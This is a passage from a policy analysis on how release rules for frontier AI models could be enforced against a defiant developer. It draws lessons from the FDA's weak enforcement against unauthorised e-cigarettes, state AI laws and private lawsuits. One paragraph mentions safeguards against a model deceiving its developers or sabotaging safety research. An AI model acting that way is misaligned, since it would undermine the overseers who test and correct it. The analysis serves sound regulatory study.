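Congress would also have to specify who can sue if the five days pass. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), two states sued to make the federal government arrest more immigrants under a statute that said it "shall" arrest them. The Supreme Court held that the states had no right to bring the case. It added that the answer might be different if Congress expressly authorised suits against the government by particular plaintiffs who had suffered concrete harm from weak enforcement.

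Under federal election law, anyone whose complaint the Federal Election Commission dismisses can challenge the dismissal in court. If the court rules against the commission and it does not comply within 30 days, the complainant can sue the alleged violator directly. But in 2018 the D.C. Circuit held that courts cannot review a dismissal if the commission cites prosecutorial discretion as a reason for it. An AI statute with a similar provision should therefore say that limited staff and other priorities are not valid reasons to dismiss a complaint. This rule should apply only to serious breaches, such as releasing a model without evaluating it, because otherwise the regulator would have to pursue every report that arrived a day late.

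### Unauthorised e-cigarettes

The best-documented case of mass refusal to comply is the American e-cigarette market. Companies need FDA authorisation before they sell new tobacco products, including e-cigarettes. By August 2026 the agency had authorised 48 e-cigarettes, according to Tobacco Reporter's *FDA Authorizes Three Juul2 Products* (2026). More than 6,000 were on the market in June 2024, most of them unauthorised, according to GAO's *Combating Illicit Substances* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors.

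British American Tobacco estimates that unauthorised devices make up about 70% of US vape sales, a market worth £7 billion (about $9 billion) a year, according to Reuters' *US authorities raid factory making illegal Chinese vapes*. The company competes with these products and wants stricter enforcement, so it has a reason to choose a high figure. Researchers can't easily check the estimate against retail data. *The Impact of US Food and Drug Administration's Advisory and Enforcement Actions*, a peer-reviewed study of one brand, used store sales data that left out vape shops and online sellers. But *E-Cigarette Directory Laws, Sales, and Product Availability From 3 Early-Adopting US States*, another peer-reviewed study, also describes the market as dominated by unauthorised flavoured products.

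The government has acted against these sellers. The table combines the auditors' count with totals from FDA's *Advisory and Enforcement Actions Against Industry for Unauthorized Tobacco Products* as of about May 2026.

| Action | Total | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Warning letters to makers and distributors | More than 800 | FDA |
| Warning letters to retailers | More than 1,000 | FDA |
| Penalty complaints against manufacturers | 96 | FDA |
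| Penalty complaints against retailers | 146 shops and 46 online sellers | FDA |
| Injunction suits against manufacturers | 8, the latest in June 2024 | FDA |
| Justice Department actions of all kinds, fiscal years 2022–2025 | 88 | GAO |

The list of injunction suits may be incomplete, because the government has since brought cases in New Jersey, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Government Increases Crackdown on Illegal Sale of Vapes*. Of the 88 Justice Department actions, 50 only added a business to a list of online sellers that break the rules, so the total is less impressive than it looks.

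The penalties are small. The maximum for a single violation is $21,903, so the total would be about $4 million if each of the 192 retailers paid that once. In HHS's *Center for Tobacco Products v. Empire Imports, LLC* (2026), the FDA sought $21,348 from the company behind Vape.com and won by default.

Seizures have cost the industry much more. In 2025 the FDA and customs officers seized e-cigarettes worth $86.5 million in their largest operation yet, bringing the year's total to more than 6 million devices worth over $120 million. That is still only a little over 1% of the annual sales British American Tobacco estimates, if the two valuations are comparable.

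### How the FDA fell behind

The FDA began regulating e-cigarettes in August 2016 but let existing products remain on the market while their makers prepared applications. In 2017 it extended the application deadline by several years. Health groups sued, and in 2019 a federal judge in Maryland struck down the extension. *Chaney* did not bar the suit because the extension was a general policy that let companies ignore the law, not a decision about one case. Makers then had to apply by 9 September 2020, and those that did could keep selling their products for one more year.

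The FDA could not keep up with the applications. From 2018 to 2025 it received more than 26.6 million for tobacco products of all kinds and finished reviewing about 26.5 million. Almost 132,000 were still pending at the end of 2025 and had waited an average of 1,266 days, according to Tobacco Reporter's *GAO Finds FDA Holding 130K Tobacco Applications to End 2025* (2026). The law sets a target of 180 days for the scientific part of the review. Companies that applied and waited lost sales to companies that didn't, a complaint that subsidiaries of Altria and R.J. Reynolds make in a challenge to the FDA's review rule, according to Capriel (2026), in *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule*.

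Many sellers were also hard to reach. Most manufacturers on the FDA's penalty list are small vape shops that mix their own liquids, while the most popular illegal brands come from China. When customs checks became stricter, some production apparently moved to the United States. On 30 October 2026, officers raided a warehouse near Los Angeles and found about 850,000 vapes and components, including Geek Bar products, along with machinery for branding and wrapping them.

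The FDA can also seek a modest fine by itself, but only the Justice Department can ask a court for an injunction on its behalf. Department officials told the auditors that e-cigarettes were a small part of their work. US Attorneys' Offices, which handle most federal cases outside Washington, had filed 24 e-cigarette cases since fiscal year 2022. In February 2025 the Attorney General told the federal bureau that handles tobacco smuggling to move staff to other priorities.

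On 8 May 2026, the FDA issued guidance that partly ended its enforcement against e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches with pending applications. It had previously maintained that a pending application gave a company no right to sell. Many of these products remain illegal, but the agency generally won't make action against them a priority, as Regulatory Oversight's *New FDA Guidance Clarifies Enforcement Discretion Policy* (2026) explains. The guidance followed months of complaints from industry lobbyists close to the White House, and some of the officials who enforce the rules learned of it only the night before, according to Associated Press' *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026).

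Health groups and parents sued the FDA in July, in the same Maryland court that struck down the 2017 policy. They object in particular to a planned public list of unauthorised products that the agency will not act against (Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, *Public Health Groups, Pediatricians and Parents Sue FDA*, 2026). The case was still at an early stage in October, when a vape industry group and two manufacturers asked to join on the government's side (Curley, *Vape Group, Makers Want In On FDA E-Cig Enforcement Suit*, 2026).

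The FDA is still adding powers against other sellers. In December it proposed a rule that would let inspectors hold suspect products for up to 30 days while the agency decides whether to go to court, according to Tobacco Reporter's *FDA Proposes Rule to Detain Potentially Violative Tobacco Products* (2026). Congress authorised such detentions in 2009.

### Which causes would affect AI

An AI regulator would have far fewer companies to watch. Unlike a small vape shop, D can't go unnoticed among thousands of others or reopen next month under another name, and its release of a frontier model will be widely known. Concentrating on one product can work even in a crowded market. A study of the FDA's campaign against Esco Bars, a disposable vape, says it may have underestimated the campaign's effect, because its data ended in 2023 and the agency took further action the next year. Foreign supply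 is a problem in both markets, but customs officers can seize a shipment of vapes, while they can't seize model weights downloaded from a Chinese developer.

Slow reviews would be at least as damaging in AI. If testing took six months instead of 21 days, developers that complied would fall one model behind rivals that refused. Officials would then have to either punish companies for the government's own delay or let them sell untested models, roughly the choice the FDA faced. Congress could reduce this risk by funding enough testers before the testing requirement takes effect.

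The same shortage of lawyers would also affect enforcement of the FRONTIER Act, which relies on the Justice Department to bring every federal lawsuit. One case against D might need more lawyers than all eight injunction suits against vape makers combined.

Political pressure is probably the greatest threat to enforcement. There are only five or six frontier developers, so sparing one could exempt a large part of the industry, whereas sparing one seller among thousands hardly matters. Each developer is also important enough for its chief executive to take the matter to the president. The FDA's guidance came from above its enforcement staff, and D has far more money and influence than the vape lobby. Delay would add to the pressure, since millions of people might be using D's model by the time anyone proposed to remove it.

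### State attorneys general

States have acted against e-cigarettes where the FDA has not. By June 2026, 16 states had laws restricting sales according to a product's federal application status. Large tobacco companies often supported these laws. North Carolina allows shops to sell only products on a state list. To list a product, its manufacturer must certify that the product has FDA authorisation, that the manufacturer applied for it by the federal deadlines, or that an exemption applies. Vape companies argued that federal law barred the state from doing this. A federal appeals court declined to block the list because Congress had preserved the states' power over tobacco sales, according to Tobacco Reporter's *Fourth Circuit Upholds N.C. Vape Product Directory Law* (2026).

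#### California and the Midas Project's complaint

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the law's penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. The penalty section doesn't mention injunctions, but the attorney general could try to get one under California's general law against unlawful business practices.

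The first public allegation of a violation came within weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk under its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that this rating required special safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) sets out both sides.

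OpenAI replied that it had complied with SB 53. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex, but OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure that ability and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin of Encode read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

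The Midas Project seems right that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have rewritten it before the release. It is harder to say whether the company broke the law, because a judge would have to interpret a promise that OpenAI had drafted and could have changed. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The Midas Project therefore could not tell whether anyone was acting on its complaint, and SB 53 gave it no right to sue for the penalties itself.

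#### New York's RAISE Act

New York came close to adopting a law that could have stopped a developer from releasing a model. Senate bill S. 6953-A, an early version of the RAISE Act, would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have let the state's attorney general ask a court for an injunction.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that dropped this ban and brought the law closer to California's. She announced that it would take effect on 1 January 2027, with maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York's attorney general will be able to sue over missing reports and false statements, but a developer that publishes its framework and reports incidents can release a model without anyone's permission.

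#### The FRONTIER Act's opt-in

The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general who opt in enforce stricter federal duties, such as the duty to retain an IVO. Under the House text, a state must normally notify the US Attorney General before filing but does not need permission.

A federal government that wanted to protect D could still hinder the states. States opt in "pursuant to" regulations from the Under Secretary of Commerce, but the bill only says that the Under Secretary "may" write them. If the Under Secretary wrote none, D would argue that no state could opt in. The states could ask for the regulations and sue over a refusal, because courts treat a refusal to make rules differently from a refusal to prosecute. *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. FDA*, a Harvard Law Review comment, contrasts *Chaney* with *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which the Supreme Court reviewed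 an agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases. The states' lawsuit would take much longer than D's ten days.

The US Attorney General could also pause a state's case on any overlapping violations by filing a federal one. The pause would last as long as the federal case, however slowly that case moved, and would become permanent if it ended in a cheap settlement that counted as a "binding resolution on the merits". The Clean Water Act has a better rule, which blocks private lawsuits against polluters only if the government is "diligently prosecuting" its own case. Congress could apply the same condition to state cases here.

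Only the US Attorney General can enforce an emergency order, so if D defied one and the Attorney General did not act, states couldn't enforce it. They would also lose most of their own frontier AI laws. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act forbids states to "adopt or enforce" laws that impose new substantive obligations on developers concerning transparency, outside audits or incident reports on catastrophic risk. It also bars state rules that require approval before release. California might argue that SB 53 isn't "new", but the word "enforce" suggests that Congress meant to include existing laws too. States would keep general laws that don't single out AI developers, so Florida's consumer-protection case against OpenAI might survive.

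### Private lawsuits

A private citizen who wants a federal court to stop D must first show *standing*, which requires a concrete, personal injury that has already happened or is imminent, that D caused, and that the court can remedy. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers and journalists who feared the government would intercept their calls lacked standing, because a reasonable likelihood of interception was not enough. Someone who fears that D's model will help terrorists make a virus has an even weaker case, since they can't say who will suffer or when.

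Courts do sometimes let people sue over a small risk if someone has estimated its size. In 2006 the D.C. Circuit let an environmental group challenge a rule on an ozone-destroying pesticide. An expert had estimated that the rule would cause skin cancer in about one person in 200,000, or two to four of the group's nearly 500,000 members. Nobody can calculate such a figure for a model that D has refused to let anyone test, so the refusal also makes it harder for the public to sue.

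A rival developer could prove standing more easily. If it had delayed its own launch for an evaluation while D went ahead, it could show the judge its lost sales. But the plaintiff also needs a law that gives it a right to sue. Private parties generally can't enforce the food and drug law, which helps explain why the health groups sued the FDA and not the vape companies. The FRONTIER Act doesn't give private parties a right to sue developers either.

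People whom a product has injured can usually sue for damages. Juul Labs has paid roughly $3 billion to settle government and private lawsuits, according to the Associated Press' *Juul gets OK to sell updated vaping device with age-gating technology*, but it paid after its e-cigarettes had become popular with American teenagers.

#### Liability before any harm

Supporters of liability reply that a company is more careful if it expects to pay for the harm it causes. D's lawyers would warn that a jury might treat the missing evaluation as evidence of negligence, and that in many states breaking a safety law can establish negligence by itself. This pressure exists even if regulators are unwilling to act, which is an advantage when the government is friendly to D.

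Juul is mixed evidence for this. In 2019, as lawsuits and political pressure grew, it stopped selling mango, mint and other flavours that were popular with teenagers and made up most of its sales. Most teenagers who still vape now use unauthorised disposable devices from China, whose makers are harder to sue. Liability works best against a company like D, which has money and customers in the country. It works much less well when a catastrophe costs more than D is worth, or when nobody can trace the harm to a particular model.

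#### New rights to sue

Several proposals in 2026 would make it easier to sue AI companies. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act and Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would both make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents, according to Crowell & Moring. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat circulated a draft in October to help people harmed by AI systems claim damages from developers. These rights would raise the expected cost of a careless release. But they would apply only after harm has happened, so nobody could use them to stop D from releasing an untested model.

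Congress could let private plaintiffs enforce the requirements directly by authorizing citizen suits. The Clean Water Act allows these suits against factories that discharge without a permit, and an AI statute could allow them against developers that release models without an evaluation. The plaintiffs would still need standing, because the Supreme Court held in 2021 that Congress can't turn a bare legal violation into an injury.

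A duty to publish test results would help them. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), voters wanted the Federal Election Commission to make a lobbying group disclose its donors and spending. The Supreme Court held that going without information that a law required the group to publish was a concrete injury. If Congress required D to publish its evaluation results before release, people who needed those results could argue that D had injured them by withholding them. A hospital deciding whether its software was safe from the model, for example, could make that argument without having to prove that a catastrophe was coming.

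Congress would also have to change the timetable. Under the Clean Water Act, a citizen must normally give 60 days' notice before suing. A hospital that sent its notice on the day D announced the launch could not sue until 50 days after the release.
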